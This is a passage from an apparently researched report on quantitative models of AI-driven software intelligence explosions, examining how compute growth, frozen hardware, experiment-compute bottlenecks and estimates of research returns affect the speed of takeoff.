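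- The response of capability to better software comes from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect.
- The response of research to capability is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index.

The first two factors multiply to 6.5, so the loop can sustain acceleration only if the third exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

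To estimate how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage when 3.7 Sonnet was released, and that by Opus 4.8 it made them roughly four times as productive, the gain Anthropic's staff reported in a 2026 survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56.

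They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because workers may overestimate how much AI helps them and labor is only one input to research. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Even a twofold gain would amount to only about 4% per point.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list other measurements of software progress, as high as tenfold a year rather than threefold. The tenfold figure would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%. A gain of 9% per point would then exceed the threshold, but a gain of 4% still would not. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

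The calibration makes it fairly likely that the software loop was too weak to sustain acceleration by itself over that period, but it does not put the loop far from the threshold. It also can't rule out that the loops through income already make up the difference. At a software strength of 0.56, they would have to contribute 0.44 to do so, as in the invented example. Cunningham and colleagues list estimating these loops as future work.

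### Chips take longer

Modelers still have a good reason to concentrate on the software loop, because it is faster than loops that depend on new chips. The three-part condition determines whether progress accelerates, but not how soon. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the software loop first partly because of its speed.

An acceleration that depends on new chips would also be a different kind of event from a software explosion. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen expect that a developer whose AI greatly increased chip production would have to integrate it deeply into the world economy. This would give outsiders clear evidence of how powerful the AI was and make the developer dependent on many other companies. A software explosion could happen inside one company's data centers. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes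 it as faster and harder to govern than an explosion that needs new chips and factories. It therefore makes sense to treat the two separately and say that growing compute has little effect on the chance of a software intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

The distinction is less clear for a single company, which could outbid others for existing chips if its AI suddenly became much more valuable. A company with OpenAI's share of the world's compute could grow its compute seven- to tenfold this way, or about three doublings. During that growth, the economic loop might run nearly as fast as the company could sign contracts. After that, the company would have to wait for new chips.

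## How much does compute growth add over months and over years?

The value of new chips depends on how long the takeoff lasts, because a company's software keeps improving while it waits for them. A commenter on Forethought's paper expected compute to grow two- to fourfold a year during the takeoff and asked why the model left out such a large contributor. The commenter wrote that even a rough correction would help, such as an estimate that six years of progress might take two years on frozen hardware but only one if compute kept growing.

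### Half a year or a whole year of extra progress

Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, replied with a low estimate and a higher one. The low estimate includes only the direct contribution of new chips. Forethought attributes about half of recent AI progress to compute, so if compute keeps growing at its recent rate, it adds half a year of progress each calendar year on top of whatever software adds. A takeoff that would have produced four years of progress in one year would instead produce four and a half.

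The higher estimate also counts the software improvements that researchers find because they have more compute. Davidson estimated that these add about another half-year of progress per year, bringing the total to a full extra year. He calculated this for r = 0.5, and guessed that it might also be about right for takeoffs that start with r above 1, since r falls as they proceed.

The reader doubted that adding was the right operation. The reader argued that after full automation, progress should be roughly linear in compute, so ten times the compute would make everything go about eight times as fast. Extra chips would then be worth much more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

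Davidson's model implies that ten times the training compute makes research about four times as fast, so three times the compute would roughly double the pace. A company could also run more AI researchers, which might bring the speed-up to threefold. Ten years of progress might then take six months instead of twelve.

But Davidson was estimating progress over a full year, and he thought twelve months at the faster pace might still yield only about 11 years of progress. Once r falls below 1, progress slows fairly quickly, and the second six months add little. The ceiling on software has a similar effect. In Forethought's median case, it is 11 years of progress above the starting point, so a company that has already made 10 has little left to gain from software, however many chips it buys.

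The six-month figure is too low because it assumes that the company works at double speed from the first day. Compute that triples every year starts at its old level and averages only 1.8 times that level over the first year. Even if progress were exactly linear in compute, the company would need about eight months to make as much software progress as it would in a year with frozen hardware.

### How many doublings of software come from one doubling of compute

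Davidson's higher estimate relies on a rule: at r = 0.5, each doubling of compute eventually brings one doubling of software. To see why, suppose a company doubles its chips and uses the new ones only to run more AI researchers. Twice the labor yields r doublings of software, or half a doubling. Better software lets the same chips supply more labor, which yields a further quarter of a doubling, then an eighth, and so on. The total is

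r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

which equals 1 at r = 0.5. It is 1.5 at r = 0.6 and 9 at r = 0.9. At r = 1 the sum has no limit, because each round of improvement is as large as the last.

A company that doubles its chips would probably also run more experiments. If experiment compute grows as fast as the compute for AI researchers, the total becomes r / (α(1 − r)), which is the settled growth rate from the previous section written in terms of r. With α at 0.5, this doubles the total, so at r = 0.5 each doubling of compute brings two doublings of software. If a doubling of software is worth as much as a doubling of compute, as Davidson assumes in his estimate, growing compute would sustain one and a half years of progress per year instead of one.

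The rule describes the long run, after each round of improvement has had time to produce the next. It can't be used to estimate how much a company's software improves in its first few months with more chips.

### Growing compute as a faster clock

In the standard model, compute multiplies the pace of software progress by C^λ, whatever level the software has reached. Growing compute therefore takes software along the same path as frozen hardware, only sooner. If compute grows at a steady rate g_C, the progress made in a time t equals the progress that frozen hardware would have delivered in a longer time τ:

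τ = (e^(λ g_C t) − 1) / (λ g_C)

With λ at 0.6 and compute tripling every year, four months of growing compute are worth 4.5 months on frozen hardware. One year is worth 17 months, and three years are worth 9.4 years. These figures are the same for every r and hold even if software has a ceiling, but only if λ stays constant as the AI workforce grows.

Forethought's model has the same property: doubling the initial speed makes the whole takeoff happen twice as fast. Davidson therefore suggested that anyone curious about compute growth could run the online model twice, once with the initial speed doubled, since this has a similar effect to doubling compute. The match is only approximate, because at λ = 0.6 doubling the speed takes about 3.2 times the research compute. Doubling the initial speed also represents a single jump in compute rather than continued growth. To match the total progress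 from compute that triples every year, a modeler would have to raise the initial speed by 12% for a four-month forecast, raise it by 42% for a one-year forecast, and slightly more than triple it for a three-year forecast.

The same arithmetic can roughly estimate how growing compute would change Forethought's main forecast. That forecast gives software alone about a 60% chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in ten. The estimate assumes for simplicity that r stays at 1. Because software has supplied half of past progress, it would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years' worth of progress in one year by itself. Forethought's range for the initial speed-up is evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and about 60% of it is above 6.

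If compute triples every year, chips contribute half a year of progress directly and also speed up software research. An initial speed-up of 3.5 is then enough, and about 80% of the range exceeds that. The speed-up required for ten years of progress in one year falls from 20 to about 13, and the chance of that much progress rises from 17% to 31%. This shortcut roughly matches the published frozen-hardware figures, but it leaves out the ceiling, which is less than ten years' worth of progress away in some of Forethought's simulations, so the true increase for ten years is probably smaller.

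### When returns are weak

The table gives an illustrative calculation, not a published forecast, for the invented company from the previous section, with compute either frozen or tripling every year. The company has λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, so r is 0.6. Before automation, its software grows 3.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.32. Full automation immediately multiplies that rate by eight, and the growth equation is solved assuming that software has no ceiling.

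| Time since full automation | Software gain in powers of ten, hardware frozen | Software gain in powers of ten, compute tripling yearly | Extra years of AI progress from growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.97 |
| 2 years | 3.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 years | 4.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |

After four months, software has improved about 14-fold on frozen hardware and 18-fold with growing compute, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. The gains are about 290-fold and 1,000-fold after a year, and about 21,000-fold and 4 million-fold after three years.

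The last column includes the direct contribution of the new chips. In that column, a year of progress means an 11-fold increase in effective compute, which is what the company achieved in a year before automation. In the first year after automation, the company makes 2.3 years of progress on frozen hardware and 3.3 with growing compute. The difference is almost exactly Davidson's higher estimate. Slightly less than half of the difference comes directly from the chips, and the rest comes from faster software research. The share from faster research grows from about 40% after four months to about 60% after three years. Davidson's low estimate omits this contribution, so it is too low even for short periods and becomes less accurate over longer ones.

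Progress slows in both scenarios because r is below 1. With frozen hardware, after about 19 months the company's AI improves more slowly than it did before automation, when new chips were still arriving. After three years, its software improves 4.2-fold a year, only slightly faster than the 3.7-fold a year that human researchers achieved. With growing compute, software still improves 38-fold a year at that point, and the rate eventually settles at 27-fold a year.

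Compute growth makes a bigger proportional difference when automation speeds up research less. If automation only doubled the pace of software progress, the company would make 0.9 years of progress in its first year on frozen hardware, less than in a normal year before automation. With growing compute, it would make 1.6 years of progress. An automated company can therefore appear to slow down in a frozen-hardware model simply because it gets no new chips.

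The growth rate of compute also matters, but mostly over the longer period. With the original eightfold speed-up, if compute grows two- to fourfold a year (the reader's range), software improves by 2.8 to 3.2 powers of ten after one year and 5.7 to 7.3 after three. The reader's rule that ten times the compute makes progress eight times as fast is steeper than λ = 0.6 implies. If that rule were right and compute tripled every year, software would improve by 3.3 powers of ten after one year and 8.0 after three.

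### When returns are strong

With β at 0.25 instead of 0.5, r is 1.2 and the company's software was already improving faster before automation, at a rate of 2.64 a year (14-fold a year). The next table shows how long each company would take to reach a given level of software if both had an eightfold speed-up, again without a ceiling.

| Improvement in software | r = 0.6, hardware frozen | r = 0.6, compute tripling yearly | r = 1.2, hardware frozen | r = 1.2, compute tripling yearly |
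|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.3 months | 3.1 months | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Thousandfold | 17 months | 12 months | 3.3 months | 3.1 months |
| Millionfold | 7.0 years | 2.6 years | 5.7 months | 4.9 months |
| Unlimited | Never | Never | 11.4 months | 8.8 months |

The dates in the last row are slightly later than those given earlier, which assumed Forethought's faster starting pace. Compute growth also makes little difference to the timing if software has a ceiling. In the earlier example with a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, tripling compute every year would shorten the time to the first thousandfold improvement from 105 days to about 96.

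The time saved by compute growth increases roughly with the square of the takeoff's length, at least for takeoffs shorter than a year. If a takeoff would last twice as long on frozen hardware, compute has twice as long to grow and the company has twice as long to benefit from it. This is why, on the way to a millionfold improvement, new chips save less than a month for the company with strong returns but more than four years for the company with weak returns.

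Comparing the two scenarios on a single date can hide how little time separates them. Six months after automation, at r = 1.2, software has improved by 6.5 powers of ten on frozen hardware and 8.5 with growing compute. That hundredfold gap is larger than the gap between the two scenarios after two years at r = 0.6. But progress is so fast by then that the company with frozen hardware would reach 8.5 powers of ten only about five weeks later.

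Even with strong returns, new chips become the main source of further progress once software approaches its ceiling, whereas a model with frozen hardware predicts that AI will then stop improving. If the historical relationship between compute and capability still held, chips would continue to add about half a year of progress per year. That is small compared with a takeoff that has just produced ten years of progress, but it would keep accumulating.

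With weak returns (r = 0.6), a company with frozen hardware would need 9.4 years to match the software that a company with growing compute would reach in three. A modeler who expects r to be well above 1 can assume frozen hardware in a forecast of a few months and misdate the main events by only days or weeks. In a forecast of several years with r below 1, the assumption about compute matters more than most other assumptions.

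## When does a shortage of experiment compute limit progress in each scenario?

The forecasts in the previous section assume that AI researchers can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In the basic equation, research effort is L^α C^(1−α). At α = 0.5, a million times the labor produces a thousand times the research effort on the same chips, and adding more labor always helps. Skeptics of a software-only takeoff doubt this because AI research is largely empirical, and researchers who can't test their ideas may gain little from having more ideas.

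### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how easily one input can replace another. For AI research, it is

R = [α L^ρ + (1−α) C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L and C are multiples of today's research labor and experiment compute, so R equals 1 today. The new parameter, ρ, sets how well the two inputs replace each other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into the basic equation. If ρ is negative, labor and experiments need each other. L^ρ then shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and with unlimited labor only the compute term remains:

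R_max = (1−α)^(1/ρ) C

With compute frozen at C = 1 and α = 0.5, this ceiling is about 6 at ρ = −0.4 and about 30 at ρ = −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) equates research effort with the pace of software progress, which leaves out λ. Under that assumption, software could never improve more than about 6 or 30 times as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers a company ran or how clever they were. The table gives research effort for several amounts of labor, with experiment compute frozen.

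| Research labor | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 times today's | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times today's | 1,000 | 109 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

Duplicated effort lowers the ceilings further. With λ at 0.6, the pace of software progress could rise at most 2.8-fold at ρ = −0.4 and eightfold at ρ = −0.2. In Forethought's main model, which sets ρ to zero, 900 times the labor produces an eightfold speed-up at the start of the median takeoff. At ρ = −0.2, the same labor would produce only a fourfold speed-up.

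The −0.4 figure comes from a study of American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to argue that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings between about 2 and 100.

Forethought gives several reasons why these estimates may not apply to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff would change it by factors of thousands. They mostly cover short periods, but businesses with more time adapt how they work to the inputs they have, and AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. The estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

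The low ceilings are also hard to believe. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. At ρ = −0.4, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could do no better. Forethought concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Eight guesses are weak evidence against −0.4, and we can't use them to distinguish −0.2 from −0.05, a difference that matters a great deal once labor has grown a millionfold.

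### When experiments start to bind

Experiments "bind" when the company can run so few of them that more research labor barely speeds progress. A takeoff can stop accelerating well before that point. As labor grows relative to experiments, each further 1% increase in labor adds less to research effort. This pushes the effective weight of labor below α and lowers r, the returns to software research.

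With Forethought's median values, r starts at 1.2. If ρ is −0.2, r falls to 1 once labor has grown about fivefold relative to experiments, and to about 0.5 once it has grown 900-fold. A company whose AI supplied 900 times the labor all at once would see progress speed up suddenly and then slow down. Forethought judges that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labor has grown by several powers of ten. The speed of progress is roughly similar across that range, since research effort at a thousand times today's labor differs by a factor of three, but whether progress accelerates depends on the value of ρ.

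If a company splits its new chips between AI researchers and experiments in constant proportions, the chips increase both at the same rate, so the ratio between them depends only on how good the software is. A shortage of experiment compute therefore begins to limit progress at the same level of software in both scenarios, and a company with growing compute reaches that level slightly sooner.

New chips raise the ceiling, because R_max is proportional to C. If compute triples in a year, the ceiling triples, from about 6 to 17 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 96 at ρ = −0.2. The maximum pace of software progress also triples in the simple version without λ, but rises by 93% with λ at 0.6.

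The two scenarios differ more in the long run. Suppose that experiments bind fully, so that additional labor contributes nothing. Research effort is then proportional to compute alone, and the growth rate of software is

g_S = k C^λ S^(−β)

On frozen hardware, C^λ is constant and every improvement in software makes the next one slower. After t years, the growth rate of software, g_S, is below 1/(βt), no matter how fast the takeoff began. If β = 0.5, software would be improving by at most 22% a year after ten years.

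With growing compute, the growth rate of g_S is λ g_C − β g_S, which is the earlier growing-compute equation without the contribution from AI labor. Software growth therefore settles at

g_S = λ g_C / β

If the company's research staff and compute were both growing at g_C before automation, research effort was also growing at g_C, so software was already growing at this rate. Automation therefore does not permanently raise software's growth rate.

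In the long run, automation still keeps the company's software ahead of where it would otherwise have been, by an amount of time that doesn't depend on λ or β. Unlimited labor multiplies research effort by the ceiling factor, so the lead equals the time it would have taken the company's staff and compute to both grow by that factor without automation. If compute triples every year, the lead is 1.6 years at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 years at ρ = −0.2.

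The next table gives an illustrative calculation for the invented company from earlier sections, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Automation makes research eight times as fast in every column. In the "labor keeps helping" columns, AI researchers keep adding to research effort as in the basic equation, with r = 0.6. In the "experiments bind" columns, they add nothing after the initial jump.

| Software improvement | Labor keeps helping, hardware frozen | Labor keeps helping, compute tripling yearly | Experiments bind, hardware frozen | Experiments bind, compute tripling yearly |
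|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 290-fold | 1,000-fold | 39-fold | 72-fold |
| After 3 years | 21,000-fold | 4 million-fold | 280-fold | 2,600-fold |
| Long run | Fades out | 27-fold a year | Fades out | 3.7-fold a year |

Even when a shortage of experiments limits progress from the first day, the frozen-hardware company improves its software 39-fold in a year, a gain that took nearly three years before automation. The shortage is therefore a stronger reason to rule out an explosion than to rule out a year of fast progress.

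### Dividing the same chips between AI researchers and experiments

A company that cannot add chips can still run more experiments, because AI researchers and experiments use the same hardware. When better software halves the computation that each AI researcher needs, the company can keep the same number of researchers, rather than double it, and use half of their chips for experiments. This becomes more attractive as experiments become scarcer.

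Moving chips from AI researchers to experiments can increase experiment compute only so much. If AI researchers use 20% of research chips, moving all of those chips would increase experiment compute by only a quarter. If they use half, it would double. In practice the company would move fewer, since someone still has to design the experiments. Suppose a company splits its chips evenly between AI researchers and experiments, and the researchers then become 1,000 times as efficient. At ρ = −0.2, it would do best to cut the researchers' share to about 24%, which gives experiments 1.5 times as many chips. At ρ = −0.4, the best share is about 12%, which gives experiments 1.8 times as many.

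In 2024, OpenAI could have increased its compute spending on experiments and other development work by only about half, even if it had stopped serving customers and training models for release. Epoch AI estimates that this work already received roughly $4.5 billion, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. That figure rests partly on a guess about how OpenAI spread research costs over several years.

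AI systems have since taken up a larger part of research computing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share running the company's own coding models has grown 100-fold since the start of 2026, so it was at most 1% then. The announcement does not give the current share. Cunningham and colleagues think that research spending on inference is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. If the share is now 5%, reclaiming all of it would give experiments about 5% more compute. If it is 50%, reclaiming it could double the compute for experiments, but the company has already taken many chips away from experiments to reach that share.

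A company with growing compute can avoid this trade-off by running more AI researchers on its new chips. OpenAI appears to have done so. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. That month, experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so this high doesn't show how many experiments its agents could have run on a fixed stock of chips. The company calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

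OpenAI's figures also indicate how quickly a lab can reassign chips. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Moving chips from AI researchers to experiments is different, but delays of more than a few weeks seem unlikely. In a frozen-hardware takeoff, the small size of the reserve would matter more than the time needed to use it.

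### How large do experiments have to be?

Better software can increase the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers, although the analysis so far has included only the effect on researchers. If researchers can learn what they need by training small models to a fixed level of capability, then doubling training efficiency halves the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments.

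Better software then increases both inputs. If AI researchers and experiments become more efficient at the same rate, their ratio never changes and experiments never start to bind. On frozen hardware, the growth rate of software becomes

g_S = k S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, whatever the value of ρ. This condition is easier to meet than the usual one, which requires λα to be larger than β. The invented company, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, would meet it even though its r is only 0.6. However, the result depends on the compute needed for experiments and for AI researchers falling at the same rate. Experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers run on finished ones, and methods that speed up one may do little for the other. If the compute needed for an experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed to run an AI researcher, experiments will eventually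 limit progress.

If a useful experiment instead has to be close in size to the company's largest training run, the number of experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute used in that run. Better software doesn't change this ratio, because it makes the experiments and the largest run more powerful by the same factor. New chips don't change it either if the largest run grows as fast as research compute, so a company with twice as many chips runs the same number of experiments, each twice as large.

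Therefore, in this case, more chips no longer speed up the search for better software, though they still make the company's models better directly. The table summarizes long-run software growth when ρ is negative and AI labor is abundant.

| What a useful experiment requires | Hardware frozen | Compute growing at g_C |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to a fixed capability | Accelerates if λ > β, fades if λ < β | Accelerates if λ > β, settles at λ g_C/(β − λ) if λ < β |
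| A fixed amount of compute | Fades | Settles at λ g_C/β |
| A fixed share of the largest training run | Fades | Fades if the largest run grows as fast as research compute |

A company can avoid the last outcome for a while by not enlarging its biggest training run. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It could therefore run more experiments at the size of its latest flagship. This was probably temporary, since Epoch AI expected the next flagship to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

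Forethought argues that algorithmic progress cannot strictly require near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell significantly. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against the extreme version of the objection. A milder version remains plausible, because research staff grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for part of the shortage.

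Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate with some success from very small training runs to much larger ones, and that more research might improve these extrapolations. AI researchers could also help by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. But some algorithms work well only at large scale, so results from small experiments may be misleading.

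### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is the only direct attempt to estimate how well labor replaces experiments in AI research. It uses 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation includes estimates of the number of staff, the average wage, the price of computation and the amount of research compute.

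Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more of it, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), measures the strength of this response. Labor can replace experiments without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

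Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

| What counts as the research input | Estimated σ | Standard error, including data uncertainty | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.66 | No ceiling |
| Number of experiments at the size of the largest training runs | −0.10 | 0.42 | Extra labor adds almost nothing |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labor does nothing without more experiments. Two standard errors above the estimate, σ is about 0.74 and ρ is about −0.36, which would put the ceiling at about seven times today's research effort, close to the figure from manufacturing.

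The estimates differ because the two inputs had different price trends. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which suggests they were using it in place of people. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies were therefore spending a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

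The first version is based on better data, but Whitfill and Wu note that its estimate changed completely when they added training compute to the regression, although it should not have changed at all. They do not treat either version as clearly correct.

The weakest input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for it, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio they took from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, which the second version is supposed to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is weak evidence that the model is right.

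Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that the ratio was far from one-third, since OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other research and development in 2024 as for final training runs. The regression would absorb a wrong value for the ratio if the ratio had stayed constant. But GPT-5's smaller training run shows that the ratio can change a lot within a year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that large changes could make both estimates wrong.

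Neither estimate should therefore change anyone's view much. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill list experiments among several possible bottlenecks and say they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues also called the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed." They read the limited data as ruling out a software intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but they find it unclear whether experiments do. After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Forethought gave a 10% to 40% chance of effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

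AI companies could settle more of this than outside researchers can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The managers' answers would help to estimate α but would barely help to estimate ρ, because doubling labor raises research effort by 38% to 41% for any ρ between −0.4 and 0 (see the first table in this section). Cunningham and colleagues also propose using AI labor instead of human labor in the experiments. This is more promising because a company could increase AI labor a thousandfold, which would raise research effort about 5-fold at ρ = −0.4, 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0.

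## Do measurements from years of growing compute apply to frozen hardware?

Every forecast of a takeoff on frozen hardware needs a value for r, the returns to software research. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research staff grew. But compute was also rising several-fold a year, so researchers could run more experiments and try methods on larger models than anyone had trained before. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from the added compute. Anyone who applies these estimates to a company with fixed compute is extrapolating and has to guess how much to lower them.

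### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Forethought makes this guess explicitly. It reaches its median r of 1.2 after a series of adjustments, two of which correct for frozen hardware.

| Adjustment | Factor | r afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after training | 1.45 | 4 |
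| Experiment compute stops growing | 3/4 | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Forethought starts with Epoch AI's estimate that the training efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Forethought considers this the best data available. It then doubles the figure because a company can use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 for this adjustment, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought raises the figure again to account for improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Finally, it applies the decline in r described earlier, reducing r by a tenth of its value for each of three tenfold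 improvements in software.

The two hardware adjustments together reduce r by 58%. Without them, the median r would be 2.8, and the chance of acceleration would be about 97% under Forethought's range of uncertainty.

### Fewer experiments than the trend would have allowed

Forethought lowers the figure from 4 to 3 to account for the number of experiments researchers can run. In recent years, growing compute has let them run more and more experiments of any given size. They couldn't do this on fixed hardware, so each doubling of labor would bring less progress. Forethought lowers the figure by only a quarter, partly because it thinks the most important experiments are about as large as the leading training runs. Companies have not been able to run more of those, since the runs have grown along with the supply of chips. Forethought also thinks that improvements made after training depend less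 on experiments.

The standard model can imply a larger cut. If labor and experiment compute both grow steadily, the ratio that researchers observe in historical data is

g_S / g_L = r [1 + ((1−α)/α) (g_C / g_L)]

where g_L is the growth rate of research labor. At α = 0.5, if experiment compute grew as fast as labor, the observed ratio is twice r, and the right correction is to halve it. Taking off a quarter is correct only if experiment compute grew a third as fast as labor. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled every year. Halving would lower Forethought's final figure to 0.79, so software progress would slow down from the start.

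The same problem affects a range that Chan and colleagues quote. Using historical data from three subfields of AI research, Ho and Whitfill put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But their definition of r leaves out experiment compute. If experiment compute grew as fast as labor and α is 0.5, the comparable range for frozen hardware is 0.6 to 0.95, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

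Forethought's point about large experiments supports a smaller correction. If only experiments near the size of the leading training runs matter, and companies have not been running more of them, the historical data need no correction for experiments. A quarter is a compromise between these positions.

### Where the factor of 9/16 comes from

The cut from 3 to 1.7 accounts for the scale of the hardware. A company whose computing power grows tenfold can look for methods that work only at the new scale. Nobody could have tried these methods earlier, so the easiest ones have yet to be found. A company with fixed hardware doesn't gain new methods to look for in this way.

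Forethought bases the size of this cut on two older estimates of progress in image recognition. OpenAI researchers found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, which would be roughly a 650-fold gain over the same seven years. OpenAI's estimate holds performance at AlexNet's level, so it leaves out techniques that help only larger models. Forethought attributes the whole difference between the two estimates to growing hardware and therefore keeps 9/16 of the faster pace.

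This is weak evidence for the largest cut in the chain. The two groups used different methods, so scale may explain only part of the difference. OpenAI's figure also describes progress on training runs that get smaller every year, because matching AlexNet takes less and less computation, whereas a company with frozen hardware could keep its runs the same size. If new methods help more at larger scales, 9/16 is too severe a cut for that company.

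The next table shows how sensitive the results are to the two hardware adjustments. "Doubled" means applying an adjustment's factor twice, and "halved" means applying its square root. The probabilities use the same spread as Forethought, from a third of the median to three times the median. The times assume Forethought's eightfold initial speed-up and no ceiling on software.

| Change to the chain | Median r | Chance that r starts above 1 | Days until software improves a thousandfold |
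|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% | 98 |
| Experiment adjustment halved | 1.4 | 64% | 90 |
| Experiment adjustment doubled | 0.89 | 44% | 129 |
| Scale adjustment halved | 1.6 | 71% | 83 |
| Scale adjustment doubled | 0.66 | 31% | 192 |
| Both doubled | 0.50 | 18% | 349 |

Doubling either adjustment makes acceleration less likely than not. It has less effect on progress in the first year, because most of that progress comes from the initial speed-up. Even with both adjustments doubled, software improves a thousandfold in just under a year.

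Forethought also estimates r from efficiency alone, ignoring gains in what AI can do, and gets a value between 1 and 2. It concludes that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even on this narrow measure. However, it applies neither hardware adjustment to this estimate, and applying both would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8. The case for a software explosion on frozen hardware therefore depends on the extra value of more capable AI, which Forethought calls the more speculative part of the estimate.

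### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Language models provide more direct evidence on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design before 2017. They first removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

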